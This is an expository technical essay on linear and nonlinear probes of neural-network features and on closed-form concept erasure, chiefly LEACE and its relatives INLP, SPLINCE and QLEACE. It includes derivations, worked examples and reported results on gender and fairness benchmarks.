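The attentive probe helped most with models whose training had focused on patches. It raised the score of DiT, an image generator, by 24.3 points, but DINO's by only half a point. With the attentive probe, the ViT-B masked autoencoder overtook BYOL, although BYOL's network is much smaller, and CAPI overtook CLIP. The probe's size alone does not explain the gains. On the ViT-B masked autoencoder, a smaller attentive probe with about 200,000 weights reached 70.3%, while the linear probe reached 67.7% with nearly four times as many.

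Work from 2026 has not settled on a single replacement for the linear probe. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports results from four probes for each encoder: a linear probe on the patch average, a linear probe on the summary vector, a minimal attentive probe and a larger nonlinear probe. The extra probes add little compute because all four share the most demanding step, running the images through the encoder. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) uses one attentive probe of about 15.9 million weights for every video encoder, so that differences in probe size can't affect the comparison. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for retinal images, uses only a logistic regression with a fixed penalty and does not rescale the features. Its developers acknowledge that other settings could change close comparisons.

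Features can be a useful starting point for fine-tuning even when their linear scores are very low. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), the best linear probe on any layer of a frozen encoder detected abnormal kidneys with an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.840 after fine-tuning. Part of that gap may come from pooling, because the probe averaged the features over the whole volume and a small lesion would contribute little to that average.

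### When the probe does the work

A more expressive probe finds more of the information in the features, but its success is harder to credit to the encoder. If the probe is powerful enough, an encoder that only scrambles the pixels reversibly would score as well as the best encoder, because the probe could unscramble the pixels and learn the task from scratch.

This objection concerns measuring the quality of features, and it is much weaker when the purpose is to check that a concept has been removed. If a small network can infer gender from edited features, a downstream model of the same size can too, and it could reveal a person's gender even if the network, rather than the features, accounts for most of the computation.

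*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure of quality that takes the probe's effort into account. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the features of 1,000 biographies, half of which describe women, but only the sender knows the gender labels. Transmitting the labels takes 1,000 bits unless the two can use a probe to predict them from the features.

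*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two standard ways to count the bits. In online coding, both parties start with the same untrained probe. The sender transmits the first label, both train the probe on it, and they use the result to predict the second label, and so on. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

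L = −log₂ p(z₁ | x₁, θ₀) − log₂ p(z₂ | x₂, θ₁) − … − log₂ p(z_n | x_n, θ_{n−1})

where θₜ stands for the probe's weights after t examples. In practice researchers retrain after growing blocks of examples, since retraining after each one would take too long. Variational coding instead adds the cost of the labels under the trained probe to the cost of describing the probe's weights. That second cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the weights have moved from what both parties assumed at the start.

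Suppose that on one encoder's features a probe predicts at chance for the first 100 biographies, using 1 bit per label, and then predicts well, using 0.1 bits per label. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190 bits. On another encoder's features the same probe takes 800 examples to reach the same level, for a total of 800 + 200 × 0.1 = 820 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second had to learn much more of the task itself. The same calculation applies to the four points. A linear probe would need about 1,000 bits for 1,000 labels. A probe that memorizes the label of each combination needs one bit the first time each combination appears and none afterwards, or four bits in all.

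*EigenNoise* (2022) uses online code length because random features sometimes match trained ones on accuracy, and because code length varies less than accuracy with the starting weights and settings. Voita and Titov also found it more stable. But the result still depends on the family of probes. A long code from a linear probe may mean that the features hold no information about the concept, or that they hold it in a product like x₁x₂. Code length makes a nonlinear probe's success easier to interpret, but it doesn't determine which nonlinear probe to use.

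### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the choice of probe from a principle. Suppose two language models always give the same scores to the same possible next words. They may still have different features. Write γ(x) and γ*(x) for the two models' last layers of features on input x, and Λ and Λ* for the matrices that turn those features into output scores. If

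Λ* γ*(x) = Λ γ(x) for every input x

and neither model has redundant dimensions, then a single invertible matrix turns one set of features into the other. Because Λ* has full rank, one can solve the equation for γ*(x), and the solution is a fixed matrix times γ(x). If the final layer also includes constants, the features may differ by a shift as well. The two together make an affine change of coordinates.

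Lee and Kondor conclude that a family of probes should not depend on which of these coordinate systems a network learned. If one probe in the family can compute something from one version of the features, another probe in the family should be able to compute it from the other version. Linear probes meet this requirement because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

Many plausible nonlinear families fail it. Take probes that may use x₁, x₂, a constant and the product x₁x₂, which is all the four-point example needs. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new features are

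u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

The four points land on the axes, at (±√2, 0) for Z = 1 and (0, ±√2) for Z = 0. The product uv is zero at all four, so the corresponding probe learns nothing from the new features, even though they hold the same information. In the new coordinates, x₁x₂ equals (u² − v²)/2, so a probe family that includes the product also needs the squares to predict Z in both coordinate systems.

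The general theorem is that any nonzero finite-dimensional linear space of continuous scores that is closed under affine changes of the features consists of exactly the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case and quadratic probes the degree-two case. Lee and Kondor use finite dimension to express the requirement that a probe be shallow, and the result depends heavily on it. The family of neural networks with one hidden layer is also closed under affine changes, because the first layer can absorb the change into its weights. But the theorem does not cover this family, since its functions do not form a finite-dimensional linear space. Penalties on the weights depend on the scale of the features, so they break the symmetry even for linear probes.

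The number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree. With n features, a polynomial of degree ℓ has C(n + ℓ, ℓ) of them. For BERT's 768 features that is 769 for a linear probe, 296,065 for a quadratic one and about 76 million for a cubic. Lee and Kondor therefore restrict the quadratic part to a few products of linear scores:

f(x) = α₁(v₁·x + b₁)(w₁·x + c₁) + … + α_R(v_R·x + b_R)(w_R·x + c_R) + a linear score

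An affine change turns each linear score into another linear score, so this smaller family still passes the test. A probe from this family with a single product has roughly 2,300 coefficients on BERT's features. On a task about agreement between tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), such a probe raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points over a linear one across several sizes of the open language model Pythia. The gain is large, but the task suits a product especially well because it depends on whether two things agree, which is much the same problem as the four points.

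### The cost in examples

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested whether it is always safest to use nonlinear probes, which can find everything a linear probe finds and more. They used features from six language models: BERT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2. They built sentences from templates, in pairs that differed only in a marker of gender, race, religion or age, such as "man" and "woman", and mixed these with neutral sentences that they labeled at random. The share of sentences with a marker was 10%, 30% or 100%. Six models, four attributes and three shares made 72 settings, each with 300 examples.

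The linear probe, a logistic regression, was usually the best. A kernel machine, which predicts from a test example's similarity to the training examples, had a median AUROC 0.068 lower, and a small neural network 0.015 lower. The kernel machine never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005. The network beat it by more than that in four settings, three of them on BERT, and by at most 0.035. The linear probe detected the attribute in 69 of the 72 settings, the network in 53 and the kernel machine in 46, so an auditor who used only the kernel machine would have missed many cases that the linear probe caught.

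Hai and Li attribute the losses to variance. A probe's expected loss on new data is the loss of the best predictor in its family plus the extra loss from estimating that predictor from a limited sample. Enlarging the family lowers the first part and usually raises the second. For a probe with p coefficients and a much larger number n of training examples, a standard approximation puts the extra cross-entropy at p/(2n) nats. With ten features, a linear probe has 11 coefficients and a quadratic one has 66, so at 300 examples the extra loss is about 0.02 nats for the linear probe and 0.11 for the quadratic one. Suppose the products of features hold 0.05 nats of additional information about gender. The quadratic probe would gain 0.05 nats from them but lose 0.09 more than the linear probe to estimation, so it would score worse. At 3,000 examples it would lose only 0.009 more and would score better,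 although the features hold the same information.

With hundreds of features and only 300 examples, even the linear probe has more coefficients than data points, and it relies on its weight penalty to limit variance. A more flexible probe can fit noise in the sample in more ways.

Hai and Li's comparison is strong evidence for using a linear probe with 300 examples, but it does not show that the features lack nonlinear information. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can reproduce any linear score, since w·x = max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x), so the best such network is at least as good as the best linear probe. When a trained network does worse, the shortfall comes from training and sample size.

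Their settings also left nonlinear probes little to find. When every sentence had a marker, linear probes already had an AUROC of 1.000 for every model and attribute. When only a share α had one, the random labels put a ceiling on every classifier. Pick one sentence from each class at random. Even a perfect classifier has to guess if both are neutral, which happens with probability (1 − α)², so its AUROC cannot exceed

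1 − (1 − α)²/2

This is 0.755 for α = 0.3, where linear probes already scored between 0.67 and 0.73, and 0.595 for α = 0.1. With 300 examples, the significance test requires an AUROC of roughly 0.58, so if variance lowers a probe's AUROC by even 0.02 at α = 0.1, the probe can miss an attribute that is present.

In one of their simulations, neither more data nor a better probe would have helped. They placed two groups on a sphere, where the distance along the surface is greater than the straight-line distance that a linear probe can use, and added noise in every direction. Even a classifier given the exact sphere scored within 0.002 of the linear probe, because the noise had removed the advantage of measuring distance along the surface.

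Hai and Li advise against using nonlinear probes to make up for a weak audit, but recommend them as a diagnostic when a linear probe falls short of its predicted maximum. That advice suits features with an intact linear signal, such as the signal from explicit words like "man" and "woman". Linear erasure removes that signal, so a linear probe no longer has an advantage over a nonlinear one. The small neural networks that Saillenfest and Lemberger trained after LEACE still predicted gender almost perfectly, but they also had far more than 300 training examples.

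## How closed-form linear erasure works

LEACE computes its edit from means and covariances, without training anything. It followed several years of methods that also removed chosen directions from the features. To remove a direction w from a feature vector x, these methods subtract the component of x that lies along w:

x − w(w·x)/(w·w)

This is an orthogonal projection. It costs the features one dimension, and afterwards no linear score can use w.

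### From a gender direction to a formula

The early work edited word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", found the main directions among them, and removed those directions from words that should be neutral. Raters then judged whether the analogies that the embeddings produced for "she is to he" were biased. Before the edit, "midwife is to doctor" was judged biased 10 times. After it, the highest count for any analogy was 8, for "hostess is to bartender".

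The weakness of this method is that a person has to choose the word pairs. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed the differences between ten hand-picked word pairs from GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, and a linear classifier could still separate male-associated from female-associated words with 80.7% accuracy. When they instead removed ten directions learned from the data, accuracy fell to 54.4%. They had labelled the words by their position along the "he" minus "she" direction, so even a concept defined by a single direction could still be detected along many others.

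Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the direction of its weights from the features. After 35 rounds on GloVe, a linear classifier's accuracy had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. BERT's features for the biographies took 300 rounds, each of which could remove one of their 768 dimensions.

Most of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out that INLP usually trains a support vector machine, whose direction depends only on the points near the boundary between the groups. They proposed Mean Projection, which removes the difference between the two class means. On GloVe, one such projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15. INLP had also seemed to improve the embeddings, raising their correlation with human judgements of word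 similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to their own method, so the improvement had nothing to do with gender.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the best projection directly, by treating erasure as a game. A linear predictor with weights θ tries to minimize its loss on the edited features Px, and an opponent chooses the projection P, which may remove k dimensions, to make that loss as high as possible. If the predictor is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution. Let s be the vector of covariances between the features and Z. Then

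P = I − s sᵀ/(sᵀs)

where I is the identity matrix and sᵀ is s written as a row. This removes the single direction s, after which the regression can do no better than predict the average. INLP would start with a different direction, the weights of the best regression, which is why it can need more rounds.

They found no such formula for logistic regression. Their method for that case, R-LACE, enlarges the set of allowed matrices to include mixtures of projections, which makes the problem convex. It then alternates gradient steps for the two players. R-LACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP, but it still requires training and a choice of k.

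Spectral attribute removal (SAL) needs no training. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) compute the cross-covariance matrix, use singular value decomposition to find the directions in the features that covary most with the concept, and remove the top k. On GloVe, removing one direction did not affect a linear classifier's accuracy, and removing two reduced it to 50.2%. Removing one should be enough for a concept with two values. A possible explanation is that the vectors were not centred first, in which case the leading direction would largely reflect the average of all the word vectors. SAL also ignores correlations among the features, so it changes them more than necessary.

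*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) divides linear erasure methods into two groups. INLP and R-LACE are predictive methods, which train predictors to find what to remove, while LEACE is based on covariance. The theorem behind LEACE shows why covariance is enough, even when the goal is to prevent a logistic regression from recovering the concept.

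### When a linear probe can do nothing

Ravfogel and colleagues had defined features as guarding a concept against a family of predictors if the usable information is below some small ε. They noted that the earlier linear erasers could be seen as approximating this condition for logistic regression. Belrose and colleagues set a stricter goal, linear guardedness, which requires that no linear predictor beat the best constant prediction on any convex loss.

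Suppose the concept has k classes, each with a probability above zero, and let Zⱼ be 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else. The theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent:

1. The features linearly guard the concept.
2. Every class has the same mean feature vector.
3. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which holds Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) for every feature and class, is zero.

As we saw with women and men, when the means are equal, the covariance is zero and a linear predictor does no better than a constant. The same argument applies to each of the k classes.

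For the converse, that linear guardedness requires equal means, it is enough to consider cross-entropy. The best constant prediction gives each class its true share pⱼ. If no linear predictor does better, then a small change in the weights cannot reduce the loss, so the gradient at zero weights must vanish. For the weights of class j, that gradient is

E[(pⱼ − Zⱼ)X] = −Cov(X, Zⱼ)

where E stands for the average over the data. The gradient is the cross-covariance with its sign reversed, so one is zero exactly when the other is. A probe that starts from zero weights on guarded features has no direction in which to improve.

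The theorem also settles a question left open in the work on R-LACE. The exact solution for regression makes the covariance zero, so it also protects against logistic regression without further training. The same reasoning shows that Mean Projection guards a two-valued concept perfectly, as does SAL when k equals the rank of the cross-covariance matrix. The remaining task was to find the edit that does the least damage.

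### Deriving the smallest edit

LEACE considers affine edits, r(x) = Px + b. Adding a constant doesn't affect a covariance, so

Cov(r(X), Z) = PΣ_XZ

and the edit works exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this. The zero matrix does, for example, but it gives every biography the same features. LEACE chooses the edit with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖².

The derivation starts by whitening the features. Let μ be their mean and Σ their covariance matrix, and compute

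U = Σ^(−1/2)(X − μ)

The entries of U are uncorrelated with each other, and each has variance 1. We then rotate the axes so that only the first m entries covary with the concept. Here m is 1 for a concept with two values and at most k − 1 for a concept with k classes.

Each original feature is a weighted sum of these entries:

Xᵢ − μᵢ = aᵢ₁U₁ + aᵢ₂U₂ + … + aᵢ_d U_d

A linear edit replaces the weights aᵢⱼ with new ones. Because the entries of U are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change in Xᵢ is simply the sum of the squared changes in its weights. To remove the covariance with the concept, the edit has to set the first m weights to zero. There is no reason to alter the rest, so the cheapest edit keeps them as they are. Undoing the rotation and the whitening then gives the LEACE formula:

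r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of Σ^(−1/2)Σ_XZ. Read from right to left, the formula centres and whitens x, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. The mean of the features stays the same. If some features are exact combinations of others, Σ has no inverse, and a pseudoinverse takes its place.

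The derivation treats each feature separately, so the optimal edit does not depend on how the distance measure weights the features. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same edit is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, so a user doesn't have to decide which features matter most.

For a concept with two values, the cross-covariance is the single vector s and the matrix simplifies to

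P = I − s sᵀΣ⁻¹/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

The product sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is, up to scale, the best linear regression's prediction of gender from x. LEACE moves x along s, the direction that separates the class means, by an amount proportional to this prediction. Of the older methods, INLP with a regression as its classifier would use the same prediction but move x along Σ⁻¹s, which generally leaves the class means different. Mean Projection moves x along s, as LEACE does, but by an amount that ignores the correlations between features.

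### An example with two features

Take two features, each with variance 2 and with a covariance of 1 between them:

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Half of the people are women, whose mean feature vector is (0.5, 0), and half are men, whose mean feature vector is (−0.5, 0). The features are already centred, and s = (0.25, 0), so only the first feature covaries with gender.

The inverse of Σ is [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]/3, so sᵀΣ⁻¹ is proportional to (2, −1). Substituting this into the formula gives

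P = [[0, 1/2], [0, 1]]

which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). The length of s cancels out.

For example, whitening moves the point (2, 2) to about (1.15, 1.15) and turns the direction of s from the first axis to (0.79, −0.21). Removing the component in that direction leaves (0.37, 1.37), and undoing the whitening gives (1, 2).

Since x₂ is unchanged, the mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)²:

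2 − 1 + 2/4 = 1.5

Mean Projection instead uses an orthogonal projection, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). The mean squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 2.

LEACE does better because x₂ contains information about x₁. The best linear guess of x₁ from x₂ is x₂/2, since their covariance is half the variance of x₂. LEACE replaces x₁ with this guess. Women and men have the same mean on x₂, and therefore on x₂/2, so a linear probe can't use the replacement to predict gender. An orthogonal projection replaces x₁ with zero, which is a worse guess.

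LEACE's edit is an oblique projection, because it moves points at a slant to the line they land on. Earlier researchers preferred orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest place on the line or plane that remains. But the condition PΣ_XZ = 0 only determines which direction, s, must be removed. It doesn't determine where the edited points lie, so LEACE can keep them closer to the original features. The mean squared distance between the original and edited points is ‖s‖²/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s) for LEACE and sᵀΣs/‖s‖² for the orthogonal projection. The two are equal only if s is one of the principal directions of Σ, in which case the rest of the features contain no linear information about what the edit removes.

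INLP does worst on this example. The weights of the best regression point along (2, −1), and removing that direction leaves every point on the line through the origin and (1, 2). The class means still differ on that line, so INLP needs a second round, which removes the only dimension left.

Oblique projections can lengthen vectors. The point (0, 2), for example, becomes (1, 2). Belrose and colleagues found that the lengths could grow out of control when they applied LEACE at every layer of some language models. They prevented this by mixing LEACE's matrix with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. The mixture still removes the concept, because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

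Oracle LEACE, from the same paper, can make an even smaller edit if each person's gender is known when the features are edited. It subtracts the part of X that a linear regression predicts from Z. In the example, this shifts the women by −0.5 and the men by 0.5 along the first feature, a mean squared change of 0.25. Ordinary LEACE needs gender labels only to fit the edit, so it can also process new biographies whose labels are unknown.

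### LEACE on BERT's features

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP and R-LACE on BERT's features for the biographies. They applied each method to the summary vector from the last layer, then trained a new logistic regression to predict gender. For INLP and R-LACE, they tried removing between 1 and 100 dimensions.

LEACE removed one dimension and brought the gender classifier down to chance. Of the three methods, only LEACE did this with a small mean squared change to the features, although R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster. R-LACE and INLP train predictors repeatedly, while LEACE needs only means and covariances, which a program can accumulate in one pass through the data without storing the features.

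The difference in dimensions is greater when the concept has many classes. In a second experiment, the concept was a word's part of speech, with 18 possible tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's features, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

### Preserving the covariance with the task

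LEACE minimizes the total change to the features without regard to what they are for. If gender and profession are correlated, the small change it makes may fall on features that matter for profession. Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE to prevent this. Their edit has to satisfy two conditions:

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

SPLINCE removes the features' covariance with gender, as LEACE does, while keeping every feature's covariance with the task label Y exactly as it was. Among the edits that satisfy both constraints, SPLINCE is the one with the smallest mean squared change.

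When gender and the task label each have two values, the solution is short. Let t be the vector of covariances between the features and Y. Then

P = I − s vᵀ/(vᵀs), where v = Σ⁻¹(s − ct) and c = (tᵀΣ⁻¹s)/(tᵀΣ⁻¹t)

The constant c makes v perpendicular to t, so the edit leaves t unchanged. If t is a multiple of s, v is zero and no solution exists, because no edit can both remove and preserve the same direction.

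Suppose Y has a covariance of 0.2 with each feature in the two-feature example. A profession classifier trained before the edit uses the score x₁ + x₂. The table shows how the edit affects the features and this score.

| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Covariances with Y | Old score becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | (0.2, 0.2) | x₁ + x₂ |
| Orthogonal | (0, x₂) | 2 | (0, 0.2) | x₂ |
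| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | (0.1, 0.2) | 1.5x₂ |
| SPLINCE | (x₂, x₂) | 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 2x₂ |

SPLINCE changes the features more than LEACE does, but it preserves the old score's full covariance of 0.4 with profession. That covariance falls to 0.3 after LEACE and to 0.2 after the orthogonal projection. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* notes that preserving only the overall size of the covariance would be a weaker condition. An edit that changed (0.2, 0.2) to (0, 0.28) would roughly satisfy it, even though the first feature would have lost all its covariance with profession.

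The choice among these edits matters less when a linear model is retrained on the edited features. All three edits in the table produce features that depend only on x₂, so a linear model trained on any of them can compute only a constant plus a multiple of x₂. Holstege and colleagues proved more generally that if two erasers have the same null space, meaning that they remove the same directions, an unregularised linear model retrained on the edited features makes the same predictions with either one. This is because an invertible matrix converts one set of edited features into the other, and retraining absorbs that matrix into the weights.

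LEACE, Mean Projection and SPLINCE have the same null space when the concept has two values. The choice between them therefore matters mainly when the downstream model is not retrained after the edit, like the old score in the table or the later layers of a language model, or when it is retrained with a weight penalty. The smallest sum of squared weights that can compute the score x₂ is 1 after the orthogonal projection, 0.8 after LEACE and 0.5 after SPLINCE, so the same penalty shrinks the score most after the orthogonal projection and least after SPLINCE.

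All three sets of edited features contain exactly the same information, including any nonlinear information about gender, because each set can be converted into the others. A neural network that can recover gender after LEACE could therefore also recover it after SPLINCE.

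## Why the closed-form solution depends on linearity

LEACE reduces the requirement that no linear probe can recover the concept to one matrix equation, PΣ_XZ = 0, and solves it in closed form. The argument relies on linearity in four places: the proof that equal class means are enough, the effect of an edit on the covariance, what a probe retrained after the edit can do, and the search for the smallest change. Nonlinear probes cause a different difficulty in each.

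### Where the argument uses linearity

The proof in *LEACE* that equal means are enough starts from Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of a convex loss from two scores to any number of them. For a convex loss L and any predictor f, linear or not, it gives

E[L(f(X), Z)] ≥ E[L(m(Z), Z)], where m(z) is the average of f(X) in class z

So f does no better than a predictor that gives every example in a class that class's average score. For a linear f, equal class means make these averages equal, so the right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction. This last step fails for a nonlinear f, because the average of f(X) generally differs from f at the average of X. For example, if f(x) = x², the average score is the squared mean plus the variance, so classes with equal means but different variances have different average scores. To guard against a larger family of predictors,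 an edit has to equalize the class averages of every score in the family. For the family of all functions, this means making the features independent of the concept.

An affine edit multiplies the cross-covariance by P, so LEACE can compute Σ_XZ once and use PΣ_XZ as the cross-covariance after any edit. For squares and products of features, the edit turns xxᵀ into P xxᵀ Pᵀ, so P appears twice and the equation is no longer linear in P. For a hidden unit such as max(0, w·x), no fixed list of averages is enough to predict what an edit will do, so the effect of each candidate edit must be recomputed from the data.

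Any linear score on the edited features is also a linear score on the original ones, so retraining a linear probe makes no new scores available. The edit P leaves only scores that have zero covariance with the concept, so one edit is enough. This argument fails for a kernel machine with a fixed kernel k. After the edit, the machine uses k(Px, Px′), which is a new kernel on the original features, and an eraser designed only for k is not guaranteed to work for the new one. Neural networks don't have this problem because their first layer can absorb P, but the edit must then give every function the network can compute the same average for each value of the concept.

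Finally, the mean squared change E‖PX − X‖² is quadratic in P and the constraint is linear, so a formula based on means and covariances gives the minimum. Allowing nonlinear edits does not solve the problem if the target is still linear guardedness. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work on LEACE, derived the smallest edit among all functions of the features. For a concept with two values it comes to

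r(x) = x − s(π(x) − p)/Var(π(X))

where s is the vector of covariances with Z, π(x) is the true probability that Z = 1 given x, and p is the overall share with Z = 1. Using this formula requires the best possible gender classifier in advance. When s is zero, the edit changes nothing, even if π(x) identifies every woman correctly.

### Equal means with unequal variances

Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 in each of two equally common classes, with variance 1 in the narrow class and variance 4 in the wide class. Because the means are equal, s = 0 and LEACE leaves the feature unchanged.

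The best classifier assigns each value to the class with the higher density there. The two densities are equal when

exp(−x²/2) = ½ exp(−x²/8)

which gives x² = (8 ln 2)/3, or |x| = 1.36. Calling everything between −1.36 and 1.36 narrow is correct for 82.6% of the narrow class and 49.7% of the wide class, or 66.1% overall. As a score, |x| has an AUROC of 0.70, while x itself has 0.5. The log-odds of the wide class are 3x²/8 − ln 2, so a logistic regression that receives x² as an extra feature is already the best possible classifier.

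A cutoff on x alone also beats chance. Classifying every point with x above 1.36 as wide is correct for 91.3% of the narrow class and 24.8% of the wide class, or 58.1% overall. This does not contradict the theorem, because linear guardedness concerns convex losses, and the number of errors is not a convex function of the score. The four points from the earlier example allowed 75% accuracy for the same reason. With cross-entropy, any nonzero weight on x raises the expected loss above ln 2, so a logistic regression trained on enough data learns a weight close to zero.

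The difference between scores and decisions also matters for fairness. The average score is the same in both classes, but a recruiter who shortlists everyone scoring above 2 would select 15.9% of the wide class and 2.3% of the narrow one.

Small differences in variance also add up across features. With ten independent features of this kind, the best classifier sums their squares and is right about 93% of the time, and LEACE still leaves the features unchanged.

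### What it takes to stop a quadratic probe

A quadratic probe is a linear probe on a longer list of features, which adds the square of each original feature and the product of each pair. The theorem behind LEACE therefore applies to the longer list. Under any convex loss, no quadratic probe can beat a constant prediction if and only if every feature on this list has the same average in each class. This is equivalent to the classes having equal means and equal covariance matrices on the original features. With 768 original features and two classes, matching the means takes 768 equations, and matching the covariances takes another 768 × 769/2 = 295,296.

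Applying LEACE to the longer list does not help. In the example with one feature, the list is (x, x²). Only x² covaries with the class, so LEACE replaces it with its average of 2.5 and returns (x, 2.5). A downstream model that receives x can square it again, so removing the quadratic information requires editing x itself.

Let ΔΣ be the covariance matrix of one class minus that of the other. Once the means agree, a linear edit P stops quadratic probes only if

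PΔΣPᵀ = 0

Unlike with LEACE's equation, the average of two solutions to this equation is not always a solution. Suppose the first of two features has a variance larger by 1 among women, the second has a variance larger by 1 among men, and the covariance between the features is the same in both groups. Projecting onto the direction of x₁ + x₂ gives both groups the same variance, because the differences cancel, and so does projecting onto the direction of x₁ − x₂. But the average of these two projections halves both features, which removes no information. The set of permitted edits is therefore not convex, and the method for finding the smallest edit no longer applies.

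The equation also limits how many dimensions the edit can keep. Suppose ΔΣ has p positive eigenvalues, q negative ones and none equal to zero, and the edit keeps k dimensions. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span a p-dimensional space in which the first class has more variance in every direction, so the edit cannot keep any direction in that space. Because the two subspaces share no direction, k + p is at most p + q, the total number of features, and k is at most q. The same argument with the negative eigenvalues shows that k is at most p. The edit can therefore keep at most min(p, q) dimensions, which for 768 features is no more than 384. If one class has more variance in every direction, the edit can keep none, so in the example with N(0,1) and N(0,4), the only linear edit that works is to delete the feature.

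Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) ran into this obstacle in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* and settled for an approximation. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance. Their fair PCA uses only directions in which the group means are equal, and a stricter variant first discards the directions in which the group covariances differ most. The table shows results on Adult Income, a standard set of census records with 97 features. Each method kept ten dimensions, and the stricter variant first discarded about half of the directions. The gap is the difference between two demographic groups in the share of people the classifier predicts to have a high income.

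| Method | Variance kept | Linear classifier: accuracy | Gap | Neural network: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 21.8% | 82.7% | 0.18 | 89.1% | 0.20 |
| Fair PCA | 19.6% | 81.3% | 0.04 | 88.2% | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA with covariance step | 12.8% | 75.1% | 0.00 | 82.9% | 0.07 |

Matching the means closed most of the gap for the linear classifier but little of it for the neural network. The covariance step more than halved the network's gap but lowered its accuracy by five points. It also left the linear classifier no more accurate than always predicting a low income, which is right 75.1% of the time.

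Giving each class its own map avoids the loss of dimensions. In the example, multiplying the narrow class by 1.5 and the wide class by 0.75 gives both a variance of 2.25. The mean squared change is 0.25, compared with 2.5 for deleting the feature. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) develops this idea into a closed-form method, QLEACE, which removes all quadratic information about a concept. Its drawback is that it needs each person's class to edit their features, and a new biography comes without a gender label.

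Maps that differ between classes can also backfire by creating new patterns that reveal the class. The paper tested whether networks could still learn the classes after class information was erased from image datasets. LEACE consistently slowed learning, but quadratic erasure sometimes sped it up. A variant called ALF-QLEACE applies the same affine map to every image, so it cannot backfire, but it leaves some of the quadratic information in place. The paper concludes that the known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable.

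Quadratic probes are only one step more complex than linear ones, and blocking cubic probes would take millions more equations. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can protect features against every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. They note that, in the worst case, the features could contain the concept in encrypted form.

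### How much closed-form erasure leaves behind

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that gender could still be recovered from word embeddings after Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a gender direction from them. The test used the 5,000 words with the strongest gender association in the original embeddings. A kernel machine trained on 1,000 of these words classified the rest with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the edit. Clustering without labels split the 1,000 most strongly associated words into two groups that matched gender 92.5% of the time. Words like "nurse" no longer pointed towards "she", but they still had neighbours like "receptionist" and "caregiver".

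Linear classifiers can also recover gender after an edit based on hand-picked word pairs, so these results do not show how much of the remaining gender information is nonlinear. Measuring that requires starting from features that are already linearly guarded, meaning that no linear classifier can recover gender from them.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) ran such a test in July 2026 on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using features from the layer halfway through each model. The three concepts were gender in the biographies, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and whether a response was safe. Each of the 39 pairs of model and concept had 7,200 training examples. On average, after LEACE, a newly trained neural network with 128 hidden units predicted the concept 18.6 percentage points better than always guessing the larger class.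 It was within half a point of chance for only five pairs.

They then added a second closed-form step, CovMatch, to prepare for their own iterative method. CovMatch computes ΔΣ after LEACE and removes the two eigenvector directions with the largest absolute eigenvalues. This cut the average leakage to 8.9 points, with 16 of the 39 settings at chance. The improvement shows that unequal covariances accounted for much of what the network had been using. However, the loss of accuracy on a second concept, such as profession, stayed within one point in 38 settings with LEACE but in only 30 with CovMatch.

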